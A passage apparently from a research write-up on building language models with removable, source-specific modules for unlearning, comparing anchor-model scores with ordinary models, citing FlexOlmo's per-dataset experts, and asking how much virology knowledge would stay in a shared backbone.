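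Training both parts together from the start gave only weak evidence of a cleaner division. A 160-million-parameter anchor trained this way scored 33.8% on specific knowledge with its generic block, compared with 34.1% for an ordinary model after half as much training. Blocking a memory may therefore leave a model knowing roughly as much as a small ordinary model, which is more than a model trained on filtered data would know.

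Shared parameters also help with specialised text even when it has its own module. *FlexOlmo* (2025) has one expert per dataset, and removing the news expert lowered performance on news, as intended. But the router often also sent text from specialised domains to the expert trained on public data.

In a natively unlearnable model, how much of virology would stay in the backbone depends on how the developer defines a source before training. Facts that many papers repeat should stay there if each paper is its own source. They could instead collect in virology's sinks if the whole field is one source, unless medical pages outside that source also repeat them often.
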